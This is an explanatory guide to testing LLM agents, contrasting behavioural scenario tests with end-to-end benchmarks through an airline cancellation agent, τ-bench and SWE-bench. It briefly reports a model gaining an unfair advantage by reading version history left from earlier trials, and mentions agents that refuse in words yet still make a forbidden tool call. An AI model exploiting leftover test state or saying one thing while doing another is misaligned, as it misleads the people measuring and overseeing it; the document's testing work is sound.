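# Behavioural and end-to-end evaluation of LLM agents: what each covers and how to combine them in one test suite

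## What is run and what is checked: the two kinds of agent test

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model together with software that lets it look up records, change them, write to people, and take further steps once the results come back. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle bookings. A language model can respond differently to the same input, and an agent's mistakes can alter real records, so teams test their agents before release and again after changes. Much of this testing is either behavioural or end-to-end. A behavioural test puts the agent in a short scenario and checks one thing it does or doesn't do, such as asking for confirmation before cancelling a booking. An end-to-end test gives the agent a whole task and checks the result.

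### The parts of an agent and of a test

The harness is the software around the model. It holds the prompts (the standing instructions), the memory, the permissions and the control flow, which is the code that determines when to call the model again and when to stop. A tool is a function that the harness can run for the model. The model outputs the tool's name and input values, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. A new prompt can break an agent even if the model hasn't changed.

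A trial is one run of the agent on one test. The trace is the full record of that trial: messages, tool calls, tool results and, where available, the model's reasoning. Some authors call it a "transcript" or "trajectory". The outcome is the state of the environment (the databases, files and other systems the agent can reach) when the trial ends. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the flight is booked. That message is part of the trace, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

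A grader, which can be code, another language model or a person, decides whether the trial passed. Code is cheap and repeatable but tends to reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. A language model can handle open-ended answers, but its grades vary from run to run and need calibrating against people's. Human grading is expensive and takes days. The "evaluation harness" is the infrastructure that runs the tests, and is separate from the harness inside the agent.

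### An airline agent and one cancellation

The examples from here on use the airline support agent from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a public set of test tasks in which an agent serves simulated customers. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists the agent's fourteen tools. Some only read records, such as `get_user_details` and `get_reservation_details`. Others change records, such as `book_reservation`, `update_reservation_flights` and `cancel_reservation`. The agent can also call `transfer_to_human_agents` for requests it cannot handle.

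A written policy governs all of this, and four of its rules matter here:

- Before any action that updates the booking database, the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit yes.
- To cancel, it must have the customer's user id, the reservation id and the reason.
- It may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business class, or travel insurance covers the reason.
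- If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must transfer the case to a person.

The confirmation rule does not explicitly cover cancellation. The airline policy leaves it out of the bracketed examples of database updates, although the policy for the benchmark's retail agent includes it. Cancelling changes the booking database, so the sensible reading is that the rule applies, but whoever writes a test has to decide this first. According to the policy, the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, so a call to `cancel_reservation` goes through whether or not the customer qualifies.

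Suppose, as an invented example, that the policy sets the current time to 15:00 on 15 May 2024, and a customer asks to cancel her trip because her plans have changed. She booked an economy ticket for one passenger at 19:00 the evening before. She has no insurance, she has not flown yet, and the airline is operating the flight. The agent may cancel only because she booked less than 24 hours ago. A correct agent gets her user id, finds the reservation, asks for the reason if she has not given it, checks the booking time, tells her what it is about to cancel, and calls the tool only after she says yes. If she had booked six hours earlier, the agent would have to decline. Identity, eligibility and confirmation are workflow boundaries here, meaning points where the agent must check something before it continues.

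### Two choices inside one distinction

The terms "behavioural" and "end-to-end" combine two choices that a team can make separately: how much of the task the agent performs and what the grader looks at. They don't form a single scale from small tests to large, although they sound as if they do.

*Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025), by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, separates the two choices. It lists three ways to run an agent: for a single step, for a full turn (everything it does in answer to one input), or for several turns of conversation. It also lists three things to test: the sequence of tool calls with their arguments, the final reply, and other state such as files. Reducing each choice to two options gives four kinds of test for the customer who wants to cancel.

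| | Check an action on the way | Check the final state |
|---|---|---|
| **Run one decision** | The test supplies the conversation up to the point where the agent has read the reservation and knows the reason. Pass: the agent's next move sets out the cancellation and asks for a yes, with no call to `cancel_reservation`. | The test supplies the conversation up to and including the customer's yes, then lets the agent take one step against a working database. Pass: the database lists this reservation, and no other, as cancelled. |
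| **Run the whole job** | A simulated customer conducts the entire conversation. Pass: in the trace, her yes comes before the call to `cancel_reservation`. | A simulated customer conducts the entire conversation. Pass: the database at the end matches the expected one. |

The right-hand column can hide policy violations. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which measures how well language models build agents, includes an airline agent with 50 scored cases. A case counts as solved if the database ends in exactly the state that a reference list of actions would produce and the agent told the customer every fact the case requires. A judge model also scores compliance with the policy, but that score has zero weight, so an agent that cancelled our customer's trip without waiting for her to agree could still earn full marks.

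*AgentAtlas* (2026) uses this kind of gap to argue that measuring task success is not enough, and that an evaluation should score the outcome separately from the agent's control decisions and the path it took. The paper names six such decisions: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm and recover. For the twenty-hour-old booking, the agent should confirm and then act once the user says yes, while for the older booking it should refuse. The paper's study, which uses 1,342 synthetic items and eight models, demonstrates the scheme but does not establish how often deployed agents get these decisions wrong.

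The length of the run affects a test's cost more than the choice of what to check. Once a conversation has taken place, checking another line of its trace with code adds almost nothing to the cost, and a single trial can be used to check both the outcome and the agent's actions. Anthropic sketches a refund test that checks both. The ticket must end as resolved and the refund as processed, and the agent must make calls that verify the customer's identity and keep the refund at or below 100.

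A whole conversation can answer both questions, but testing one decision alone is cheaper because it uses far fewer model calls. The better reason to do it is that in a full conversation the agent may go wrong early and never reach the cancellation, so the trial doesn't show whether it would have asked first. Starting at the decision avoids this problem. About half of LangChain's test cases for four of its agent applications were single-step, and the company reports that regressions (things that used to work and no longer do) often occur at individual decision points.

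### How companies and researchers use the words

Published usage departs from this table in several ways. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers who work on coding agents, contrast behavioural evaluations with end-to-end benchmarks in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. The behaviours they mean are discrete actions, such as asking a question when the instructions lack detail or running the validator after editing a build file. They complain that a benchmark's composite score moves by a few points and nobody knows why, but they still want both kinds of test.

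This contrast changes both the length of the run and what is checked. Their sample test doesn't fit it neatly, because it runs a whole, very small job but checks an action. The agent gets a question about the weather in Mountain View and runs through to its answer, and the test passes if a web search appears anywhere among the tool calls. Gemini CLI's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, the guide for Google's command-line coding agent, emphasises what is checked: which tools the agent calls, in what order, and whether it avoids destructive commands, rather than the wording of its final answer.

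In July 2026, the software company Red Hat distinguished the two kinds of test by what does the grading. In behavioural testing, code checks whether the agent works, while in what Red Hat calls "agent evaluation", a judge model scores how well it works. Behavioural tests cover response times, leaked personal data and whether the reply contains expected words. They also cover unnecessary tool calls, and one sample test sends the agent "Hello" and fails it if it calls any tool. By this definition, using a judge model to read the trace and check whether our agent had asked for confirmation would not count as behavioural testing, even though it checks one simple action.

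LangChain's *How we build evals for Deep Agents* (March 2026) describes all of its evaluations as end-to-end runs, but the team chooses each one to measure a particular behaviour, such as whether the agent issued its tool calls in parallel. Some runs finish in one step, while others take ten or more turns, with a second model playing the user. Unlike Google, LangChain uses "end-to-end" to describe only how the agent runs, not what the evaluation tests.

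Academics also use the term "behavioural" loosely. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of ways to validate agents, places 105 of its 262 primary papers under behavioural validation, a category that includes benchmarks that score outcomes. Safety researchers also use "behavioural evaluation" for a different kind of test, which measures a model's dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter or deceive.

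From here on, a behavioural test, also called a scenario-level test, is one from the upper left of the table. It runs a short scenario and checks one observable action or omission. An end-to-end test is one from the lower right. It runs a whole task in a working environment and checks the final result. Mixed cases are also useful, and a description such as "a whole run with a check on the trace" is clearer for them than either name.

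### Tests with a mocked model

Both kinds of test call the live model, whereas ordinary unit tests of an agent replace it with a mock, an object that accepts the same requests and returns replies a developer wrote in advance. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) reports on this practice at BMW and Amazon Web Services. A mock responds instantly, costs nothing per call and returns the same reply every time, so a developer can force a situation that a live model might reach only after many attempts.

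Tests with canned model replies find faults in the harness. Suppose the canned reply is a call to `cancel_reservation` with the customer's reservation id. The test can check that the harness passes the id on unchanged, and that it retries when the booking system times out instead of telling the customer that the cancellation succeeded. *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*, from the payments company Block, puts retries, turn limits and tool-call validation in this group of tests. Red Hat adds errors in parsing the model's replies and in assembling prompts. Prompt assembly errors deserve more attention than they get. If a coding error drops the cancellation rules from the prompt, a behavioural test will show an agent that cancels too freely, and developers may wrongly blame the model. A unit test that inspects the prompt will show immediately that the rules are missing.

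A test in which the developer scripts the model's responses cannot show whether the model would have asked for approval. Similarly, LangChain keeps tests of the underlying software out of its model scores because any model passes them.

The two kinds of test are harder to tell apart when a test mixes canned and live replies. In one of their case studies, Kohl and colleagues tested an agent that helps drivers with their cars. They scripted the opening of the conversation with mocked replies, switched to the live model, and checked that the agent looked up appointments and booked one for winter tyres. This is a behavioural check because the live model made the decision being tested. The script was just an easy way to reach that point in the conversation. Block instead records a real model's replies once and replays them in later tests. These tests exercise only the code around the replies,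 so they will still pass after the live model has changed.

### The test pyramid and CheckList

Software engineers have long arranged their tests as a pyramid. Many quick unit tests of small functions form the base, integration tests of how the parts work together sit above them, and a few slow tests of the entire system are at the top. Kohl and colleagues explain that the upper layers usually run only if the lower ones pass, so a failure in a quick test prevents a slower one from running. They apply the scheme to agents almost unchanged, with mocks in the middle layer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends four layers and also allows mocked replies at the base. Block departs further from the pyramid and sorts its layers by how much uncertainty is acceptable in each.

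There is no agreement on where behavioural tests belong in the test pyramid. LangChain compares single-step tests to unit tests, while Mullen and Gunderman call theirs both "unit-style" and "integration". Behavioural tests seem to belong in the middle, because they are short, like unit tests, but depend on a live model. The same test can pass one day and fail the next with no change to the code. A single trial is therefore weak evidence, and the original pyramid does not account for this variation.

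The word "behavioural" also came to language models from software engineering, where behavioural testing, or black-box testing, means checking what a system does with an input without looking at its internals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method based on that principle. At the time, researchers judged language models mostly by their accuracy on held-out examples, and the paper argued that a single aggregate figure hides where a model fails. With CheckList, the tester lists the capabilities a task needs, such as handling negation, and writes many small tests of three types for each capability.

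In the CheckList paper, two models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored 92.7% and 94.8% on a standard test of telling positive sentences from negative ones. Their similar accuracy hid a large difference on a common kind of sentence, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", where BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon each failed at least 90% of the same sentences. In a user study, practitioners who had CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

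CheckList tested models that took in text and returned a label, so a test could consist of a sentence and its correct label. An agent reaches the point of cancelling only after a conversation and several tool calls, so a behavioural test has to set up that history before it can check what the agent does next.

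## How a behavioural test works

A behavioural test recreates the situation just before a failure that has happened or might happen. It then runs the live model from that point and checks the tool calls the model makes. The main example here is the rule that the airline agent must not cancel a booking before the customer confirms.

### From a failure to a test

Mullen and Gunderman advise starting with a recent mistake and finding the one obvious action the agent missed, such as running the unit tests before declaring a coding task done. Kundel and Chua (2026), in *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals*, give similar examples for "skills", which are organised sets of instructions for an agent. A test can check whether a skill fails to trigger, or whether the agent skips a required step or leaves extra files behind. A complaint that the agent "handles cancellations badly" is too vague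 to test until it is narrowed to a specific action.

The test's author also has to decide what counts as correct. Anthropic's standard is that two experts in the subject, working independently, should reach the same verdict on a trial. The confirmation rule doesn't meet this standard because it is unclear whether the rule covers cancelling. If the airline decides that it does, the agent's prompt should include that decision as well as the test. If only the test includes it, the agent may fail for following its instructions as written.

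For the customer who booked twenty hours ago, the test could look like this:

```
test "no cancellation before the customer confirms":
    repeat 3 times:
        db = new_database(clock = "2024-05-15 15:00")
        db.add(reservation "R1", owner "U1", cabin "economy",
               booked "2024-05-14 19:00", insurance none, flown no)

        agent = start_agent(live_model, full_toolset, policy, db)
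        agent.load(saved_conversation)   # agent has her id and reason,

# and has already read R1

        trace = agent.run(until = "message to customer", max_steps = 5)

        assert "cancel_reservation" not in trace.tool_names
        assert trace ends with a message to the customer
        assert judge(last message, "Does it ask her to approve
                                    cancelling R1?") is yes
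```

The booking time makes her eligible, so cancelling at this point is wrong only because she hasn't agreed to it. The saved conversation has to match the database. If the booking times differ, the agent faces a contradiction unrelated to the rule.

Each trial gets a new database because an agent that wrongly cancels R1 in the first trial would leave nothing to cancel in the second. Leftover state can also help an agent. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from earlier trials.

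The run continues until the agent writes to the customer, since the agent might reasonably look up the flight's status before asking. The step limit ends the run if the agent keeps repeating the same steps.

The first assertion would be too weak alone, because an agent that crashes or refuses also cancels nothing and would pass. The other two require the agent to have asked for approval. A judge model grades the third because this agent asks in an ordinary message, which can be phrased in many ways.

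It's worth running a new test on the agent before fixing the fault. If the test passes, it hasn't reproduced the failure, so a pass after the fix won't show that the fix worked.

### What an assertion can check

Most behavioural tests use a few kinds of assertion, and each has a weakness that the author should know about.

| Assertion | Airline example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent called a tool | It calls `transfer_to_human_agents` when the customer has already flown one leg | It may have made the call for some other reason |
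| The agent did not call a tool | It makes no call to `cancel_reservation` before she says yes | An agent that does nothing passes |
| The call had the right arguments | It cancels R1 and not her other booking | Free-text arguments differ between correct runs |
| One call came before another | It reads the reservation before cancelling it | It may have ignored what it read |
| The agent asked a clarifying question | She has two trips to Denver, and it asks which one she means | Code has trouble recognising a question unless the agent asks through a tool |

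Some testing software compares the agent's whole list of tool calls with a reference list. *Evaluation Criteria*, in the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit, describes three ways to do this. EXACT allows no missing, extra or reordered calls. IN_ORDER requires the listed calls in the listed order but allows others in between, and ANY_ORDER drops the ordering requirement. LangChain's *Agent Evals* has similar modes, including "superset", which requires at least the listed calls, and "subset", which allows only those calls. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if their arguments also match.

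Suppose the reference list for a confirmed cancellation is `get_reservation_details` followed by `cancel_reservation`, both for R1. An agent that also looks up the customer's profile fails under EXACT and passes under IN_ORDER, which seems right. But an agent that also cancels her second booking passes under IN_ORDER too, because IN_ORDER ignores extra calls. Subset matching would catch the second cancellation, but it would also pass an agent that made no calls. It's safer to write a separate assertion for a forbidden action than to rely on a matching mode to exclude it.

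ADK scores each turn 1 or 0 and averages the scores over the conversation. With a pass threshold of 0.8, an agent that cancels too early in one turn out of five still passes. A test of a mandatory rule therefore needs a threshold of 1.0.

In a full conversation, comparing tool calls can't check the confirmation rule, because the customer agrees in a message, not through a tool call. LangChain's strict mode compares the order of messages but allows their content to differ, so "What would I lose?" counts the same as "Yes, go ahead". The rule needs a separate check that, before every call to `cancel_reservation`, the agent proposed cancelling that reservation and the customer then agreed. A judge model can identify the proposal and the agreement, and code can check the order and the reservation id.

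ADK also lets the test writer state a rule in a sentence and have a judge model answer yes or no. It runs the judge several times and takes the majority answer. One sample rule requires the agent to call a geocoding tool before a weather tool. Code can check that without calling a model and gives the same answer every time. A judge is more useful for another sample rule, which requires the agent to ask about age, prior conditions and medication before giving individual advice.

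### Gemini CLI's rules and Red Hat's golden queries

Google has turned much of this into rules for people who contribute tests to its coding agent, Gemini CLI. The *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* requires every test to assert on at least one tool call, and tells contributors not to check for particular words in the final answer because the model's wording varies. Contributors must also leave the default set of tools in place, because a test that removes a tool the agent might wrongly choose can't show whether the agent would have avoided it. Contributors run each test at least three times before submitting it, and new tests go into a category for tests that usually pass.

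A validation program checks some of the rules automatically. It rejects tests that have no prompt, file-editing tests that supply no files, and tests that refer to a tool that doesn't exist. Without the last check, a test that forbids the airline agent from calling `cancel_booking` would always pass, because the tool's name is `cancel_reservation`.

The ban on checking prose suits a coding agent, which does most of its work through tools. It suits the airline agent less well because the policy requires that agent to ask for confirmation, which it does in prose.

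Red Hat does check prose, in a simple way. Its tests live in a data file of "golden queries", each listing a message to the agent, the tools it should call, some words the reply should contain and a category. A small program sends each message to the live agent over HTTP, compares the set of tools called with the expected set, and searches the reply for the words. An airline entry in this format might be:

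```
- query: "I'm user U1. Please cancel R1, my plans have changed."
  expected_tools: ["get_reservation_details"]
  expected_elements: ["R1"]
  category: confirmation
```

The message contains everything the agent needs, so the agent should read the reservation and then ask the user to confirm. If it calls `cancel_reservation`, the test fails because that tool isn't in the expected set. A harmless call to `get_user_details` would also fail the test if the expected and actual sets must be equal, as Red Hat's greeting test with its empty list implies. The word search is too lenient, because an agent that reads the reservation and wrongly replies "I can't cancel R1" passes both checks.

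The format makes the test suite easy to extend because anyone can add a case without writing code. Red Hat stores its attack messages the same way. For these, it checks tool calls as well as replies, because an agent may refuse in words and still make the call. The expected tools and words need reviewing whenever the tools, prompts or model change, and Red Hat makes the agent's author responsible for this. For an agent that gains new tools every week, it recommends waiting until the tools change less often.

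### CheckList's test types applied to an agent

The golden queries above are all single cases with known answers, which CheckList calls minimum functionality tests. CheckList also defines two types of test that compare a pair of cases, and both work well for agents.

A minimum functionality test for the airline agent uses the simplest version of our cancellation example. The customer is eligible and has given her user id, the reservation id and her reason. The agent should ask her to confirm the cancellation. If it fails, there's little point in running harder versions.

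An invariance test changes part of the input that shouldn't affect the result and checks that the result stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is positive or negative. Google's commercial sentiment service changed its prediction for 20.8% of them. For the agent, the test could replace "cancel my trip" with "I won't be flying after all, can you call it off?", or add a typing error. The agent may word its reply differently, but it should still ask before cancelling.

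A directional expectation test changes something that should affect the system's output. When Ribeiro and colleagues added insults such as "You are lame" to the tweets, the Google service's score became noticeably more positive 34.6% of the time, which should never happen. The airline version keeps the customer's message the same but makes the booking thirty hours old, so the agent should now decline. If the ticket then becomes business class, the agent should go back to asking for confirmation.

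Agents make these comparisons noisier. CheckList counted an invariance failure only when the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, which filtered out trivial shifts. An agent's decision comes without a probability, so the tester has to run each wording several times and compare how often the agent asks first. With one trial per wording, a difference may just be variation between runs.

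The tester can run the paired tests without knowing the right answer to each case. Ribeiro and colleagues ran theirs on unlabelled tweets, and an airline could reword old customer messages in the same way. But the plain cases are still necessary, because an agent that always cancels without asking behaves the same under every wording and so passes every invariance test.

CheckList also generated cases in bulk by filling templates with lists of words. In its user study, participants who had templates produced an average of 198 cases per test, compared with about seven for those who worked unaided. Running that many cases was practical because each needed only one short prediction. An agent test needs a live run for every case, so it will usually have to rely on a few well-chosen wordings.

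### Testing where a behaviour should not occur

Directional tests check that the agent changes its decision when the facts change. A test suite also needs tests of behaviour that should stay the same, because developers may break it when they change the agent to make a failing test pass. LangChain notes that if a test of file reading fails, the developer will probably adjust the prompt or the tool's description until it passes. Mullen and Gunderman suggest automating this by having a language model rewrite its own prompt until the failing test passes, with the other tests used to check that nothing else has broken. Those tests can only detect problems in the behaviour they cover.

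When Anthropic was tuning web search in Claude.ai, it wanted to stop the model searching unnecessarily without losing its ability to do extensive research when needed. A team that tests only whether an agent searches when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. Anthropic wrote tests for both cases, using some queries that needed a search, such as finding the weather, and others that the model should answer from what it already knew, such as "who founded Apple?". Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests. Anthropic's account gives no figures, so it doesn't show how far the model had erred in either direction.

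An agent that searched the web for every message would pass Mullen and Gunderman's weather test, but Red Hat's greeting test would catch it.

The confirmation rule needs the same treatment. If the only test is the one in pseudocode above, a developer could pass it by instructing the agent to ask for approval before every action, which would make the agent exasperating to use. A second test should start when the customer says yes and require the agent to call `cancel_reservation` for R1 without asking more questions. A third should ask for a flight's departure time and fail the agent if it asks permission to look it up. Eligibility also needs tests in both directions, because an agent that refuses every cancellation would pass a test that only checks for improper ones.

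### Efficiency ratios

An agent can do everything the rules require and still waste time. LangChain measures this by comparing a run with an "ideal trajectory", a sequence of steps that gets the right result with no unnecessary actions. For the request "What is the current time and weather where I live?", the ideal agent identifies the user, finds their location, and then fetches the time and weather in parallel. LangChain's example of an inefficient run also gets the right answer, but it includes an unnecessary call and makes its calls one after another.

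| | Ideal | Observed | Observed ÷ ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent steps | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Tool calls | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Seconds | 8 | 14 | 1.75 |

LangChain also calculates a "solve rate", which is the ideal number of steps divided by the time the agent took. Here it is 4/14, or 0.29 steps per second, compared with 4/8, or 0.5, for the ideal run. A run that gets the task wrong scores zero.

The ratios depend on who defines the ideal. For simple tasks, the best route is usually obvious. For open-ended ones, LangChain uses the best-performing model so far as the baseline and revises it as models and harnesses improve, so a ratio can get worse without any change in the agent. The ideal also has to include mandatory steps. If a three-step ideal for a cancellation omits the confirmation, an agent that properly asks for it takes four steps and scores 1.33, worse than one that cancels without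 asking.

For this reason, it is better to measure efficiency than to pass or fail a test on it. LangChain checks correctness first and compares efficiency only among models that are accurate enough. ADK is stricter. It reports tool calls, model calls, tokens (the units of text a model processes) and time for every test, but never uses them to decide whether a test passes, and it rejects any attempt to set a threshold for them.

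### Should a test grade the path?

Anthropic has found that the common practice of requiring a specific sequence of tool calls makes behavioural tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the tests' designers didn't anticipate. It says it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took.

The objection is sound, but grading the result doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-Bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. τ²-Bench relies heavily on the final state of the database, and a fixed expected result can also reject a solution that the test's designers didn't foresee. The customer would presumably agree that the solution was better, but the airline might want to close the loophole.

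Anthropic's own examples also check the path an agent takes. Its sample refund test requires an identity check, and its sample test for a coding agent requires calls that read a file, edit a file and run the tests. Anthropic presents both as illustrations of the available graders and says that teams use fewer in practice.

For a simple task with one best solution, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman recommend a strict check that the agent reached a particular milestone. For a complex task, where the model may take an unexpected but correct route, they would drop the fixed sequence and use a looser check, such as a judge model that decides whether the agent's steps solved the problem safely.

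This advice is sensible for most steps, but task complexity shouldn't determine how to test a safeguard. If the customer wants to cancel one trip, rebook another and add a bag, the task becomes complex and has many acceptable routes, but the agent still needs her approval before it cancels anything. A judge asked to assess the run as a whole might overlook missing approval, which a specific check of the trace is more likely to catch.

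It is more useful to ask whether skipping a step would be wrong even if the outcome were right. An agent that cancels the right booking without asking has still broken the policy, so Anthropic's objection doesn't rule out the confirmation check. Nor does it rule out checking that the agent obtained the customer's user id, or that it transferred the case when she had already flown part of the trip. The eligibility check should be looser. The agent must have seen the booking time before it relied on the 24-hour rule, but the test should accept the booking time from any tool.

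Rules about a preferred route don't belong in a behavioural test. It makes no difference to the customer whether the agent reads her profile or her reservation first, and a test that requires one order will fail good runs. One of Gemini CLI's examples of behaviour worth testing is reading several files in one tool call instead of one at a time. That saves time and money, but a slower agent can still complete the task, so this belongs with the efficiency measurements unless the extra time or money is itself unacceptable.

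A matching mode that is too strict can fail an agent that followed the rule being tested. LangChain recommends strict matching for cases such as looking up a policy before authorising an action, and ADK uses EXACT matching by default. Both modes would fail an agent that looked up the policy, made one extra harmless query and then authorised the action. IN_ORDER matching enforces the same order but allows the extra query.

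Some steps are harder to classify. Anthropic's sample coding test and Mullen and Gunderman's advice both include a check that the agent ran the unit tests, although an agent could write a correct fix without running them. If a team would reject a correct fix because the agent hadn't run the tests, then running them is a requirement, and the team can reasonably fail the agent for skipping them. If the team would accept the fix, it should grade the code instead.

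## How an end-to-end test works

An end-to-end test takes more preparation than a behavioural test because the agent has to be able to finish the job. The test must include a working database, a customer for the agent to talk to, and the correct final state. The τ-bench family of benchmarks provides all of these. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, has published three versions since June 2024.

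### One cancellation from start to finish

A task for the customer who booked twenty hours ago could look like this, in a simplified version of τ-bench's format:

```
task "cancel a booking made twenty hours ago":
    database:           new copy, clock = "2024-05-15 15:00"
                        U1 holds R1 (booked 2024-05-14 19:00) and R2
    agent receives:     policy, full toolset
    customer receives:  "You are U1. Your plans have changed and you
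                         want to cancel R1 but keep R2. Ask how much
                         money you will get back."
    expected actions:   cancel_reservation(R1)
    agent must state:   "240"
```

Before each trial, the test software loads a new copy of the database and gives the agent the policy and the tools. It also gives a second language model instructions for playing the customer. The agent never sees these instructions, so it has to learn what the customer wants from the conversation. The two models exchange messages, and between messages the agent calls tools that read or change the database. The trial ends when the simulated customer has finished or the conversation reaches a turn limit.

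The grader then checks the final database and the facts the agent told the customer, as AppSci-Bench does. A trial must pass both checks (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*).

The database comparison catches mistakes the test's author didn't anticipate. If the agent also cancels R2, or books a replacement flight nobody asked for, the databases differ and the trial fails. The message check is much cruder because it only searches for matching text. An agent that promises "two hundred and forty dollars" fails, while one that promises $1,240 passes because the figure contains "240".

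Requests that the agent should refuse need more than a database check. If she had booked thirty hours ago, the correct final database would match the starting one, so an agent that crashed on its first step would pass. The test writer can guard against this by requiring a particular fact in the reply, or by checking the trace to see that the agent read the reservation.

### From τ-bench to τ³-bench

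The original benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, and its simulated customers can only talk. *τ²-Bench*, released in June 2025, added technical support tasks for a phone company. In these tasks, each simulated customer has a simulated phone, with tools for actions such as switching off airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through their part of the repair.

Code checks the result of each telecom task, so nobody has to write the final database by hand. Each task combines several small faults, and each fault comes with code that creates it, code that fixes it and code that checks the result, such as whether the phone has service. The agent can pass with any sequence of actions that leaves the phone working. A program assembles the tasks and confirms that each one stays unsolved until every fix has run. The program generated 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses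 114 of them.

Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026, adding voice conversations and a banking domain and correcting the older tasks. In banking, the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant policy, and some of its tools are mentioned only in those documents. According to Sierra's announcement, the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of the tasks. Success rose only to 40% when the researchers supplied the exact documents each task needed, so search was just part of the difficulty.

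Scores have since risen quickly. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* compile published results, and Artificial Analysis has more recent results for banking. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a Princeton University leaderboard for agents, covers the 26 airline tasks left after removing those with known problems.

| Domain | Added | Earlier score | Later best score |
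|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | June 2024 | 74%, GPT-4.1 (June 2025) | 91.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 (August 2026) |
| Airline | June 2024 | 56%, GPT-4.1 (June 2025) | 83.1%, on the 26 remaining tasks (undated) |
| Telecom | June 2025 | 34%, GPT-4.1 (June 2025) | 99.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 (May 2026) |
| Banking | March 2026 | 25%, GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 51.3%, Qwen3.8 Max (about August 2026) |

The two columns of scores are only roughly comparable, since the task versions, simulated customers and harnesses may differ.

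### The same test for a coding agent

A coding benchmark usually replaces the database with a container, an isolated environment that holds a project's files and the software needed to run them. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent receives an issue, such as a bug report, from a real open-source Python project and edits the code to resolve it. The benchmark needs no simulated customer because the issue contains the whole request. Digital Applied (2026) describes the benchmark as 500 human-validated tasks from an original set of 2,294.

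The grader then runs the project's tests. Some of them fail before the agent starts and must now pass, while others already pass and must keep passing. In one of Anthropic's sample tasks, the agent must fix a fault that lets people log in with an empty password. An agent could make the failing tests pass by rejecting every login, but any existing test of a normal login would then fail.

The existing tests detect damage, as does checking the records that should stay unchanged in the airline database. They are less thorough because they only cover behaviour that somebody had already tested, whereas the database comparison covers every record.

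Terminal-Bench applies the same approach to broader technical jobs, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model.

### What only a whole run can show

In an end-to-end test, the agent works from a history that it helped to create, including its own mistakes, whereas a behavioural test gives it a correct history to start from. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misunderstands an instruction in its first step but shows no visible sign of trouble until it falls into an infinite loop. In a simpler case from Sierra's voice tests, the agent mishears one letter of a customer's name or email address, so authentication fails, and so does everything that depends on it. A behavioural test that began after authentication would miss this failure.

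Whole runs also show whether the agent carries information correctly from one step to the next. Suppose the customer cancels R1 and then asks to book another flight "on the same card". A test of the booking step alone would probably supply the card number, but in a whole run the agent has to find and use it. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors become more frequent as the conversation grows and agents act on outdated constraints.

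Side effects are another reason to run the whole task. An agent may cancel the right booking but also issue a travel certificate that nobody requested. The test can only detect changes in systems the grader inspects, so comparing reservation databases won't reveal that the agent emailed the customer twice.

Tool failures are harder to set up because the test writer has to make the tool fail on purpose. Huo and colleagues note that agent frameworks rarely provide a way to do this. Suppose `cancel_reservation` times out after the booking system has already processed the request. The agent should look up the reservation before it tries again or tells the customer that the cancellation failed. A behavioural test can check for that lookup, but an end-to-end test shows whether the customer ends up with a cancelled booking and an accurate message.

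### The arithmetic of long runs

Small error rates matter in long tasks because they compound. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the errors are independent and the agent never recovers from one, the whole run succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 98% of the time would complete about 67% of its tasks (0.98²⁰) and fail about a third.

The formula especially underestimates agents' success at coding. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), a study of diagnosing agents' mistakes from their traces, found a median of 14 events per trace on τ²-bench and 35 on SWE-bench, with a maximum of 250. If every event were a step with a 98% chance of success, the formula would give an overall success rate of 75% for 14 events, 49% for 35 and less than 1% for 250. Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026.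 An agent that couldn't recover from mistakes would need to get each of 35 steps right about 99.85% of the time to reach that score.

This is partly because agents correct their own mistakes. A coding agent can write a faulty line, run the tests, read the error message and fix the line. If an agent repairs half its errors before they do harm, a 98% success rate per step has the same effect as 99%, and success over twenty steps rises from 67% to 82%. The independence assumption can also fail in the other direction, because one early misunderstanding can cause several later errors.

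Steps also differ in how much damage they can do. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of actions in each τ-bench trial with that in a successful reference run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra mismatch in the number of environment-changing actions reduced the odds of success by 96%, compared with 19% for read-only actions. Environment-changing actions made up about 14–18% of all steps, or roughly three in a run of twenty. If only those three mattered, and each succeeded 98% of the time, the run would succeed 94% of the time.

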